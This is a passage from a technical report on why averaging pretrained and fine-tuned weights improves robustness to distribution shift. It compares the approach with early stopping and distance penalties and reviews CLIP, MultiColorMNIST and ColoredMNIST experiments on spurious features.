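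Lin and colleagues assume unlimited data, so a model can't overfit to noise in its training set. They use this to distinguish their explanation from those based on variance. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because variance in Ramé and colleagues' decomposition means any difference in predictions between training runs, including differences that arise because the runs happened to learn different features.

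The independence of the failures matters most. In the worked example, a single model is clearly wrong only when three features fail together, and the ensemble only when at least five do. Suppose one event sends all the spurious features to the same class. At p = 0.9, that class is wrong 60% of the time. The single model then loses 2 to 3 and the ensemble 4 to 6, so both are 40% accurate and averaging doesn't help.

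Many real shifts change several features together. Turning a photograph into a pencil sketch, for example, removes colour, texture and background. If the spurious features disappeared instead of becoming misleading, the invariant features would determine the prediction and both models would be right. The theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a spurious feature always points to some class.

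Independent failures also imply a low cross-error. In the worked example, both models are wrong on 1.8% of cases, which is 13.5% of either model's error. The measured peaks for CLIP and similar models implied a share of 77% to 89%. That estimate was rough, but it is so much higher that the real models probably share many features, or fail together for reasons the theory omits, such as images that are hard for any model.

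### Removing spurious features instead

Much of the earlier research on distribution shift tried to stop models from using spurious features. Invariant risk minimisation, the best-known approach, trains on data from several environments and aims to keep only the features that predict the label in all of them. Lin and colleagues note that it has strong guarantees for linear models, but it can need a large number of environments, is hard to optimise in deep networks, and has repeatedly failed to beat ordinary training on real datasets. They present averaging as an alternative that works in practice, and say their conclusion goes against the conventional focus on invariant features.

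In this theory, invariant features are still the best ones to use. A model that used one invariant feature and no spurious ones would be right under any shift. A single model with two invariant and three spurious features would also never fail if it gave the invariant ones double weight, since they would add 4 points against at most 3 from the spurious ones. Averaging is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know which features are invariant.

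*Deep Feature Reweighting* is a more direct method that retrains only the network's last layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* suggests that it works by finding the units that carry the signal and giving them more weight.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue for using as few features as possible. They prove that a rule based on few features carries over from training to test data if the two distributions overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the rule uses, even if they differ arbitrarily on everything else. Each extra spurious feature the rule uses makes this condition harder to meet, because the distributions must overlap on that feature too.

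The two results are compatible, because Aaronson and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a rule to generalise, and a rule that doesn't meet it can still do well. In the dog, cow and camel example, the average gives the right answer for a combination of shape, fur and background that never occurred in training, because the logits add up and shape contributes the same amount in any combination. The sparse rule "use shape only" would be safer, but training data in which all three features agree don't favour it over "use background only".

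A third option is to make models learn different features on purpose. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that networks learn the simplest features first and then keep relying on them. It penalizes similarity between models during training to push each one to learn new features. In its language-model experiments, ensembles of small models did better than larger single models on shifted data. Focusing on difficult examples worked less well because it led either to the same solutions as ordinary random ensembles or to spurious correlations.

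## Theory: shrinkage toward the pretrained weights and early stopping

The shrinkage account treats mixing as a form of regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data in the hope of doing better on other data. Two older methods, stopping training early and adding a penalty to the training loss for distance from θ0, also keep a network near its starting point. If mixing works only by shrinkage, a well-chosen stopping time or penalty should do as well as the best mixture.

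### How far each method moves the weights

Suppose the training loss in one direction is ½·s·(θ − θ1)², with its minimum at the fine-tuned weights θ1. The curvature s measures how sharply the loss rises away from the minimum. For a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, trained on half the average squared error, the curvature for each weight is the mean square of its input. An input that hardly varies in the training data therefore has a small s, and the data only weakly constrain its weight.

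Each method ends up at some fraction of the way from θ0 to θ1:

- Mixing travels the fraction α, whatever the curvature.
- Gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishingly small steps) travels 1 − exp(−ts) by time t. The slope is s times the remaining distance, so that distance decays exponentially.
- A penalty of ½·λ·(θ − θ0)² leads to s/(s + λ), the point where the pull of the loss toward θ1 balances the pull of the penalty toward θ0.

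| Curvature | Mixing, α = 0.5 | Early stopping, t = 5 | Penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| s = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Early stopping and the penalty keep nearly all of the change in directions that the data constrain strongly and almost none in directions that the data barely constrain, whereas mixing keeps half of the change in every direction. All three methods pull the weights toward θ0, but no choice of t or λ reproduces a mixture unless the curvature is the same in every direction.

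Scaling the penalty in each direction by the curvature s does reproduce weight averaging. With the penalty ½·λ·s·(θ − θ0)², the curvature cancels and the solution lies a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the way from θ0 to θ1 in every direction, so λ = 1 gives the equal mixture. For a linear model, this penalty measures how much the predictions on the training inputs have changed, whereas the ordinary penalty measures how much the weights have changed. Distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs, has the same effect here. If the training data determine all the weights, fitting a linear model with squared error partly to the labels and partly to the zero-shot model's predictions gives exactly a mixture of θ0 and θ1.

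### The two-weight example again

The earlier linear example had zero-shot weights (1, 0.5), fine-tuned weights (0, −1) and a right answer of zero for every input. The fine-tuned −1 can come from label noise, because a little noise is enough to distort the weight of an input that hardly varies. The loss has curvature 1 in the first weight and 0.01 in the second. Starting from the zero-shot weights, gradient flow reaches exp(−t) and −1 + 1.5·exp(−0.01t) at time t.

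| Point | First weight | Second weight | Reference error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 (zero-shot) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| t = 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| t = 5 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| t = 40 | 0.00 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| t = 100 | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 0 | −1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Best mixture for shifted data | 0.46 | −0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

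At t ≈ 40, the first weight has moved all the way to its correct value and the second has moved a third of the way, which is also correct. The shifted error is close to zero, compared with 0.31 for the best mixture. Any stopping time between about 1.3 and 121 gives a lower shifted error than the best mixture. The penalty does almost as well, with a shifted error of 0.0004 at λ = 0.02.

Choosing the stopping time is harder than the table suggests. Between t = 5 and t = 100, the reference error never exceeds 0.002, so we could not distinguish these stopping times with a modest set of noisy reference examples, even though the shifted error ranges from almost zero to 0.2 over the same interval.

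The example also favours early stopping, because the harmful change is in the direction that the data barely constrain. Suppose instead that the second input is a spurious feature. In the reference data it varies a lot while the first input hardly varies, and the right answer is minus the second input's value. Under shift the right answer is always zero. The endpoints are the same as before, so the best mixture still has a shifted error of 0.31, but the curvatures have swapped. Gradient flow now brings the second weight to zero at t ≈ 0.4, when the first has barely moved, and by the time the first is right the second has reached −1. The lowest shifted error on this path is 0.99, and the best penalty does no better.

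Linear theory therefore favours early stopping when fine-tuning hurts performance by fitting noise in poorly constrained directions, and mixing when it hurts by learning a strong pattern that fails under shift.

### What theorems on linear regression prove

Early stopping is provably similar to the distance penalty, which statisticians call ridge regression. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) compares gradient flow at time t with a penalty of strength λ = 1/t. The error of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of the penalty, and the ratio is between 1 and 1.22 when each is optimally tuned. These results assume that training starts from zero weights, but they also apply to fine-tuning if we measure each weight from its pretrained value. When λ = 1/t, the fractions of the distance to the least-squares solution that the two methods cover differ by at most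 about 0.2 in any direction.

Momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next, narrows the gap. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, prove a ratio of at most 1.54 under their matching of t to λ. With optimal tuning, and averaged over the possible true weights, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.035. This comparison is an average, so it doesn't conflict with the example above, where early stopping beat the penalty for one particular set of true weights. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the link to mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, with inequalities it describes as general and "hence somewhat coarse".

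Gradient flow is an idealisation, because real training takes finite steps and changes their size. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, give the exact path for any starting weights and any sequence of learning rates. After k steps, the share of the original distance that remains in a direction of curvature s is

(1 − η1·s)·(1 − η2·s)·…·(1 − ηk·s),

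where η1 to ηk are the learning rates. For small steps this is close to exp(−ts), with t the sum of the learning rates. They prove that the stopped model always solves some ridge problem with a separate penalty for each direction. Going the other way, to reach the solution of a given ridge problem by stopping early, may take a separate learning rate for each direction.

Their error formula also allows the test inputs to come from a different distribution than the training inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift and this report counts as a diversity shift. The shift doesn't affect the training path. It changes only how much an error in each direction adds to the test error, as when the second input's mean square went from 0.01 to 1 in the example. Sonthalia and colleagues give conditions under which early stopping lowers the error, because the error from an unlearned signal falls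 during training while the error from fitted noise rises. They also give conditions under which it doesn't help, for instance when the loss already includes a strong enough penalty. Their analysis assumes that the true relation between inputs and answers stays the same, so it doesn't cover a spurious feature whose meaning changes.

Using a single coefficient for all directions can greatly increase the error. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, study a linear model that learns a sequence of tasks with the same true weights. In one case with two tasks and two weights, the first task's data determine the first weight well and the second poorly, and the second task's data do the reverse. During the second task, the model should therefore barely change the first weight and largely relearn the second. Zhao and colleagues prove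 that a penalty with one strength for both weights, even the best one, can have an error arbitrarily many times larger than a penalty with a separate strength for each. Mixing with a single coefficient is even more restricted, because it doesn't adapt to the curvature as the uniform penalty does.

### A penalty mixes at every training step

The penalty's connection with mixing is most direct inside the training loop. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, rewrite one step of gradient descent with a penalty on distance from the old weights as

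θ ← (1 − ηλa)·θ + ηλa·θ0 − η·(gradient of the new task's loss),

where η is the learning rate and a is the importance of a weight to the earlier tasks. The step therefore mixes the current weights with the old ones and then moves along the gradient.

The penalty still differs from one mix at the end because every step shrinks the effect of all earlier gradients. With ηλa = 0.01, a gradient from 100 steps ago keeps 37% of its effect. New gradients keep pushing the weights back toward θ1, and on a quadratic loss the weights settle s/(s + λa) of the way there. That fraction is the same in every direction only if importance is proportional to the new task's curvature, but methods of this kind calculate importance from the old tasks.

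The formula also shows that if ηλa exceeds 1, the step overshoots the old weights instead of mixing toward them. With one such method, training a small image network with 1.2 million weights became unstable when as few as five weights crossed this limit. Lubana and colleagues fixed this by performing the mixing as a separate operation. Combined with a second change, which measures importance relative to past tasks, this raised average accuracy by 6.2% and reduced forgetting by 4.5%. They tested on sequences of tasks, with no distribution shift.

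### Early stopping and penalties on CLIP

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet many times, varying the learning rate, the length of training and the strength of a penalty λ‖θ − θ0‖², among other settings. They plotted each network's accuracy on ImageNet against its average accuracy on the five shifted sets, and compared the results with the curve traced by changing α. No setting they varied matched the best mixing curve. For example, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but reduced it by 8 under shift. Stopping early, training for fewer epochs and lowering the learning rate all gave networks below the curve. The trends were similar with stronger data augmentation.

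Closeness to the pretrained weights θ0, a common explanation for why mixing improves robustness, can't be the whole explanation. A low learning rate or a short run also keeps the weights near θ0, but those networks did worse than mixtures. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024), for example, takes the success of mixing as evidence that staying closer to the pretrained model improves robustness, and proposes a training method that penalises distance from it.

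One alternative, an exponential moving average of the weights during training, did reach the curve. After each step, it replaces the average μ with β·μ + (1 − β)·θ, where θ is the current weights and β is a number just below 1. Wortsman and colleagues tried two versions. One starts the average at θ0, so after T steps it equals a mixture of θ0 and the average of the later weights, with weight α = 1 − β^T on the later weights. In a run of 10,000 steps, β = 0.9999 gives α ≈ 0.63 and β = 0.999 gives α ≈ 1. Because this version is itself a mixture with θ0, its success is not independent evidence.

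The other version corrects for the starting value, so it gives θ0 no weight of its own. It also improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and mixing its result with θ0 could improve robustness further. Across the two versions, changing β moved the network along the mixing curve or slightly outside it.

When fine-tuning was limited to the last layer, the methods performed more similarly. Several alternatives traced curves shaped roughly like the one from mixing, and mixing matched or beat methods that needed more compute. Penalizing distance from the zero-shot weights usually did slightly worse than distillation. One possible reason is that distillation and mixing coincide in the linear calculation, while the distance penalty follows a different path. That calculation applies only loosely here because these classifiers used cross-entropy.

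Mixing also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the curve, because it can be done after a run has already gone on too long. Onda and colleagues trained their bird-naming model for 40 passes, and the equal mixture still recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost on unfamiliar birds. On the birds the model had trained on, the mixture scored 91.5%, up from 91.1% before mixing.

Training-time methods can still match weight mixing when they fit the task. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) adapts text-to-video search models, adding a "keep loss" to training to preserve their general search ability. One training run with this loss reached the same point as mixing a model trained without it, with no need to choose α. The full method still beat mixing ordinary fine-tuned weights, but the paper attributes that lead to a separate training term that teaches the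 time-sensitive task.

### Why the CLIP results differ from the linear prediction

The linear example suggests one reason averaging can do better than early stopping. If a network learns easy spurious features early, those features lie in directions of high curvature, and a short run learns them before much else. Early stopping then keeps the spurious features and cuts the later learning. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally is crude, since it halves everything the network learned in fine-tuning, but that includes its reliance on the spurious features.

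Real optimisers also don't follow the gradient-flow path. Many of the CLIP runs used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore move faster than under plain gradient descent, and early stopping is much less able to keep poorly constrained weights near their pretrained values. In the original two-weight example, if both weights moved at the same speed, the lowest shifted error on the path would be 0.125 instead of nearly zero. That is still lower than the best mixture's 0.31, so the optimiser alone would not reverse the ranking.

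Random scatter in the weights may matter more. Each training step uses a small batch of images, so the weights jitter around the path that gradient flow would take. An early-stopped network is a single point on this noisy path, often taken while the steps are still large because the learning rate in these runs fell gradually toward the end. Averaging many points cancels much of the jitter. Using networks fine-tuned with different random seeds, *Model Stock* (2024) similarly argues that mixtures beat the fine-tuned network because their weights are closer to the centre of the distribution of fine-tuned weights. This could explain a gain over the fine-tuned endpoint, but it doesn't directly explain one over the zero-shot model, which isn't a draw from that distribution.

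The moving-average result supports the idea that scatter matters. Without noise, averaging points along gradient flow gives much the same shrinkage as a penalty. If the share given to each point decays as exp(−λt), the average travels exactly s/(s + λ) of the way, the same as with a distance penalty. *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (Qian and Qian, 2019) reports that Neu and Rosasco proved a version of this for training on random batches. The moving averages in the CLIP experiments give the most weight to the latest points, so they don't match a penalty exactly, but under linear theory they should still protect the poorly constrained directions similarly. Yet the averages reached the mixing curve and the penalty did not. Averaging therefore seems to do something beyond shrinkage, and cancelling the scatter is a natural candidate. Comparing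 the two on runs with much larger batches, where there is less scatter to cancel, would test this.

### Fine-tuning theory beyond fixed features

The linear formulas apply to a neural network only while its first-order expansion around θ0 remains accurate. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove that the expansion remains accurate for sufficiently wide transformers when training starts from pretrained weights. They also show that gradient descent, stopped at the right time, has an expected squared error on the new task of at most order 1/√N after training on N examples.

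Their stopping time depends on the label noise, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix for the training inputs (which correspond to the curvatures s), and how far the pretrained function is from the target function. The proof assumes that the kernel can represent the difference between these two functions. It covers regression and measures error on the task being learned. It gives a reason for stopping fine-tuning after a few passes, but it gives no bound for shifted data and does not compare early stopping with mixing.

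A network whose features change during training can behave differently from one with fixed features. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a model in which each coefficient is the product of two trained weights, only a few inputs matter, and pretraining has already found some of them. They prove that, in a limit where the two weights of each pair become balanced, gradient training favours solutions that reuse the pretrained inputs with the same signs. Reusing such an input adds no penalty, whatever the size of its coefficient, while each new input adds a penalty proportional to the size of its coefficient.

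Pretraining reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose 50 of 10,000 inputs matter and pretraining has correctly found 45 of them. If the data are noise-free, the number of examples needed is 50 + 5·log(10,000) ≈ 96, compared with 50·log(10,000/50) ≈ 265 without pretraining, up to constants. If the data are noisy, a suitable stopping rule ends training after it has found the missing relevant inputs and before it picks up any new irrelevant ones, though irrelevant inputs inherited from pretraining can remain.

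This ties the model to θ0 less strongly than a distance penalty or a mixture would. The model keeps the pretrained choice of inputs and the signs of their coefficients, but in the limit it refits the coefficients' sizes to the new data at the very start of training, so no stopping time recovers the pretrained sizes. Mixing with the pretrained weights moves them partway back.

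## Controlled tests on synthetic image data

The ImageNet variants can't show which features an averaged network relies on, because nobody has a list of the features CLIP uses or of the ones that fail when the test images are sketches instead of photographs. Some researchers therefore create their own shifts. They add a cue to the training images, such as a coloured patch that predicts the label, and break the link between cue and label in the test images, so they know which feature is spurious and can choose how often it fails.

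### Many colour cues, or one

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin and colleagues test their feature account on MultiColorMNIST, a synthetic dataset they built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image shows one digit and 32 patches, each in one of ten colours. In the training images, the digit determines the colour of every patch. On a five, for example, the first patch is always white and the second is always yellow. The digit's shape is the invariant feature, and the patches are 32 spurious features, each of which predicts the training labels perfectly.

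In the test images, each patch keeps its usual colour with probability 1−p and otherwise takes a random one. A random colour is the usual one a tenth of the time, so a patch still matches its digit with probability 1 − 0.9p, which is 37% at p = 0.7 and 19% at p = 0.9.

The control, SingleColorMNIST, gives all 32 patches in an image the same colour, so there is only one cue. On each dataset, the researchers trained two small networks with 64 hidden units from different random weights, then added their outputs to make an output ensemble. They repeated this with 20 random seeds. The table gives the mean accuracies in per cent.

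| p | 32 cues: network 1 | Network 2 | Ensemble | One cue: network 1 | Network 2 | Ensemble | Chance that a colour still matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 54.9 | 55.0 | 54.9 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 45.9 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.4 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 55.3 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 27.9 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19 |

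With 32 cues, the ensemble beats both networks in every row. The gain over the better network peaks at about 7 points near p = 0.7 and falls to under 3 at p = 0.9. When p is small, each network alone is nearly always right, and as p approaches 1, the colours lose the information an ensemble could pool.

To see which patches each network used, Lin and colleagues blacked out the patches and recorded how much the predictions changed. Each network depended on its own subset of patches, and the ensemble depended on more patches than either network did. This is the most direct support for the feature account, because the researchers knew that the patches were spurious.

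With one cue, the ensemble does no better than a single network. At p = 0.7, averaging 16 networks gave 37.35% accuracy, against 37.40% for one. As the last column of the table shows, the networks' accuracy is within about half a point of the chance that the colour still matches, so they relied on the colour and not the digit's shape, even though both predicted the training labels equally well. Networks that rely on the colour make the same mistakes, so averaging them does not correct those mistakes.

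The trained networks do worse here than the feature model predicts. In that model, a network that had learned both shape and colour would at worst tie between the correct class and the one the colour indicated when the colour was wrong, but the trained networks gave shape almost no weight.

The networks with 32 cues also left much of the available information unused. A network that read only the shape would lose no accuracy at any p. At p = 0.9, a simple vote among the 32 patches would be right on slightly more than half of the images, while a single network is right on about 26%. Adding networks recovers part of the difference. In a separate set of runs at p = 0.7, accuracy rose from 71.7% for one network to 78.9% for two, 84.4% for four and 86.8% for sixteen. At p = 0.9, sixteen networks reached only 34.5%. Most of the gain came from the first few networks, as the variance formula predicts,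 and the networks share the remaining error.

### What the two datasets test

Both datasets are diversity shifts by the definitions used so far, because the digit still determines the correct label and a five in the colours of a three never occurred in training. A rule that averaging helps under diversity shift and fails under correlation shift is therefore wrong for SingleColorMNIST.

The full theory of Ramé and colleagues does better because of its support-mismatch term. With one colour, every run extends the same rule to the unfamiliar images, so the error is bias. With 32 patches, different runs extend different rules, so much of the error is variance. The feature model makes the same predictions based on feature overlap, since two models with identical features have the same expected accuracy as their ensemble. Both theories predict both outcomes, so the experiments don't distinguish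 between them.

Ensembling alone can improve accuracy when networks rely on different unreliable cues. Neither shrinkage nor flatness can explain the gain, because there were no pretrained weights to shrink toward and no weights were averaged.

MultiColorMNIST follows the theory's own definition of the data, so its patches fail independently by design. This favours the feature account. The experiment tests whether separately trained networks rely on different patches, but it can't test whether backgrounds, textures and colours fail independently in photographs.

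The control can be read as the opposite extreme, in which all 32 patches fail together. Even if the two networks used different patches, those patches would have the same colour, so the networks would make the same error. At p = 0.7, the ensemble gains 7 points if the patches fail independently and nothing if they fail together. Natural shifts presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, but we can't determine where from synthetic data.

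The results also provide little direct evidence about weight averaging. Lin and colleagues trained their networks from different random starting weights, so a network made by averaging them would probably have performed poorly, and neither network was a zero-shot model. They left weight averaging on MultiColorMNIST to future work.

One simulation tested weight averages in the feature model itself, using vectors with known features instead of images. With p = 0.9, each of two models had 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and they shared 4 of the invariant features and 1 of the spurious ones. Over 1,000 runs, mean accuracy was 94.3% and 93.9% for the individual models, 98.9% for their output ensemble and 99.9% for their weight average. This confirms that weight averages can gain from shared invariant features if networks fit the feature model's assumptions, but it isn't evidence that real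 networks do.

### Reversing the colour rule

Ramé and colleagues averaged weights on ColoredMNIST, which has two classes and three sets of digits. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first set, 80% in the second and only 10% in the third. They trained on two sets and tested on the one left out. When they left out the third set, the networks learned a colour rule that was reversed in the test data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with all models selected using data from the training sets.

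| Method | Tested on 90% set | Tested on 80% set | Tested on reversed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 |
| Output ensemble of 20 runs | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 |
| Weight average of 20 runs | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 |
| Weight average of 60 runs | 69.3 | 72.3 | 10.3 |
| Weight average, selected runs only | 71.3 | 72.9 | 10.0 |

On the reversed set, every method scores about 10%, as would a network that used only the colour. Both the bias formula and the feature account predict this failure, since all the networks follow the same colour rule.

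On the other two sets, weight averaging was slightly harmful. The drop was largest on the 90% set, where the average of 20 runs scored 2.4 points below a single run, while the output ensemble scored only 0.5 below. The extra drop suggests a failure of locality. These runs used a small convolutional network made for digit images instead of the pretrained ResNet-50 in the main experiments, so they lacked the shared pretrained start that usually keeps weights close enough to average. Selecting runs by validation accuracy avoided most of the drop, but only because it averaged very few runs.

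Ramé and colleagues conclude that methods that look for invariant features remain the best choice for correlation shift, but this depends on how the model is selected. When they selected models on the shifted data, invariant risk minimisation reached 58.5% on the reversed set and a related method, Fishr, reached 58.9%, against 21.5% for a single ordinary run. When they selected on the training sets, the same two methods scored 10.2% and 10.1%, no better than the averages. Without labelled examples of the shifted data, all of these methods would have failed.

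### Mixing pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Two further studies combine weights from a pretrained network with planted cues. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, come closest to the CLIP setting. They added a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position depending on the label. They pretrained networks on data where some or all of the images had the box, then fine-tuned them for 100 passes on images without it. After matching up the units, they measured accuracy along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Unlike in the CLIP setting, the spurious cue comes from the pretraining data and the clean images are used for fine-tuning.

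With a small or medium learning rate, there was no barrier on images with boxes along the line between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, and both networks responded similarly when the experimenters removed or moved the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared, and the fine-tuned network no longer depended on the box. A barrier also appeared if every pretraining image had a box, because the pretrained network had then learned to ignore the picture entirely and had nothing useful to carry over.

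In a related experiment, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on 2,500 clean images and showed how strongly a network's reliance on the box can survive fine-tuning. The first column of the table gives the share of pretraining images with a box. The last column gives the score on images that keep the box but show a picture from another class, so a high score means that the network follows the box.

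| Share with box | Fine-tuning | No box | Box matches label | Box in random place | Box kept, picture swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 60% | Medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 90% | Small learning rate | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| 90% | Medium learning rate | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| 60% | Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

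A network with 75.8% accuracy on clean images can fall to 17.5% when the box is in a random place, so accuracy on clean images is almost useless for judging whether the network still uses the cue.

The last row is the paper's own method. One term in its training objective raises the loss at points on the line between the current and pretrained weights, and another makes the network's internal representations similar with and without the box. This removes nearly all of the reliance on the box by moving the weights to a region where averaging them with the pretrained weights gives a high loss.

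These results fit poorly with the feature account of weight averages. Networks that could be joined by a line without a large barrier tended to rely on the same cue, and a barrier separated networks that relied on different cues.

The conflict may not be general. Lubana and colleagues conjecture only that networks without a linear connection use different cues. They say that networks with different cues can still be linearly connected, especially if the cues are about equally complex. Their definition also considers only whether a network is sensitive to a cue at all, whereas the zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models may use many of the same features to different degrees. Their account of the path is about barriers, so it doesn't establish whether any mixture beat both endpoints.

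Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, found direct evidence of a gain from combining weights, but not from averaging them. They fine-tuned a pretrained network separately on sets of coloured digits to tell odd from even, then added multiples of the resulting weight changes to the pretrained weights.

In one experiment, the link between colour and parity was opposite in the two sets, so a network that used only colour would have accuracies on the two sets that add up to about 100%. The best combination, with the full first weight change and 0.6 of the second, scored 79.5% and 62.5%, a total of 142%. It must therefore have used the digits to some extent, which fits the idea that opposite colour cues partly cancel. But it was much less accurate than the separately fine-tuned networks, which each scored 96.2% on their own set.

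In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested on a third set whose colour rule was closer to the first set's and conflicted with the second's. The two fine-tuned networks scored 88.1% and 45.1%, the best combination scored 91.7%, and fine-tuning directly on the third set gave 92.2%. The best combination added 1.2 times the first network's weight change and subtracted 0.6 times the second's, so it does not lie between any of the models. Li and colleagues chose it from 676 combinations by its accuracy on the third set. When one network has learned a cue that is wrong for the test data, and labelled data are available to show this, subtracting that network's weight change can work better than averaging it in.

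A direct test of the CLIP result would need a zero-shot model, a fine-tuning set with a planted spurious cue, and accuracy measurements for weight averages of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) has the first two. It fine-tunes a CLIP model on CIFAR-10 images whose tint is correlated with the label, and the shifted images also have padding around them. Starting from CLIP and training on randomly tinted images each helped, but doing both gave the highest accuracy under shift, so pretraining alone had not dealt with the tint. Testing the averaged models on images with random tints and no padding would show whether averaging reduces reliance on the tint. Testing them on padded images whose tint still correlates with the label would measure the gain from other sources.

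## Measurements of disagreement, errors and features in trained networks

Researchers can count how often two real models make mistakes on the same image, even though nobody can list the cues that a network trained on photographs relies on. The formula for the best α depends on that count, because under squared error a mixture beats both models only if their cross-error is below each model's own error.

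### How often the two models disagree

Wortsman and colleagues measured disagreement between zero-shot CLIP and versions with a fine-tuned last layer, where the mixture is exactly an output ensemble. Their main measure, prediction diversity, is the share of test images on which exactly one of the two models is right. If the zero-shot model is wrong on a share e0 of the images, the fine-tuned model on a share e1, and both on a share c, then

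prediction diversity = e0 + e1 − 2c.

Prediction diversity, the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets wrong, is also the denominator of the formula for the best α when error rates replace squared errors. If the models are wrong on 40% and 45% of images, and both are wrong on the same 33%, prediction diversity is 40% + 45% − 2 × 33% = 19%. For fixed error rates, higher diversity means fewer shared mistakes.

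Part of prediction diversity reflects only the accuracy gap between the two models. On ImageNet, the large zero-shot model scores 76.6% and the version with a fine-tuned last layer scores 85.2%, so prediction diversity is at least 8.6% even if the zero-shot model is never right where the other is wrong.

The researchers also used three other measures:

- The complement of Cohen's kappa is (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − agreement expected by chance). If two models agree on 80% of images, it is 0.2 when chance agreement is negligible, as with 1,000 categories, and 0.4 when chance agreement is 50%.
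- Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to every category. It can be high for models that always choose the same category, if one is much more confident than the other.
- The complement of centred kernel alignment compares the models' internal representations, by checking whether they treat the same pairs of images as similar.

Two last layers fine-tuned on the same images end up almost identical, so Wortsman and colleagues used pairs fine-tuned on different random halves of ImageNet as a stronger comparison. They report that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models make diverse predictions on ImageNet and the shifted sets, even though both compute the same image vectors.

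### Which model the mixture follows

When two models disagree, their average either matches one of their predictions or gives a third answer. Suppose the zero-shot model gives "lemon" a logit of 9 and "orange" 6, while the fine-tuned model gives them 7 and 8. Averaging the logits equally gives 8 and 7, so the mixture predicts "lemon". It matches the zero-shot model because that model's margin of 3 is larger than the fine-tuned model's margin of 1.

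Wortsman and colleagues counted these overrides at α = 0.5. The table shows which way the count went, along with the accuracy of the large model and its equal mixture, again with only the last layer fine-tuned.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Equal mixture | Does the zero-shot model override more often than it is overridden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 83.7 | No |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.3 | No |
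| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 89.6 | Yes |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 63.0 | Yes |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.7 | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 79.7 | Yes |

The mixture leans toward whichever model is more accurate on that test set, although nothing in the method identifies the test set. This may be because the models' margins differ between test sets. The margin is the gap between a model's largest and second-largest logits, averaged over the test images. The zero-shot model has the larger margin under distribution shift, and the fine-tuned model has the larger one on ImageNet.

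Leaning toward the better model explains why the mixture stays close to it, but not why it does better. A mixture that always followed the better model would only tie with it. To beat it, the mixture must also follow the weaker model on enough of the images that only the weaker model classifies correctly. An average margin over a whole test set can't show whether it does. The accuracies show that, compared with the better model, the mixture gains more correct answers than it loses on all five shifts but loses more than it gains on ImageNet.

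Overrides also don't depend on whether the chosen answer is correct, and a larger margin may only mean that a model's logits are on a larger scale. These measurements cover last-layer fine-tuning. Models with every layer fine-tuned may behave differently, and they tend to be overconfident under shift, as the calibration measurements show.

### Images that only the mixture gets right

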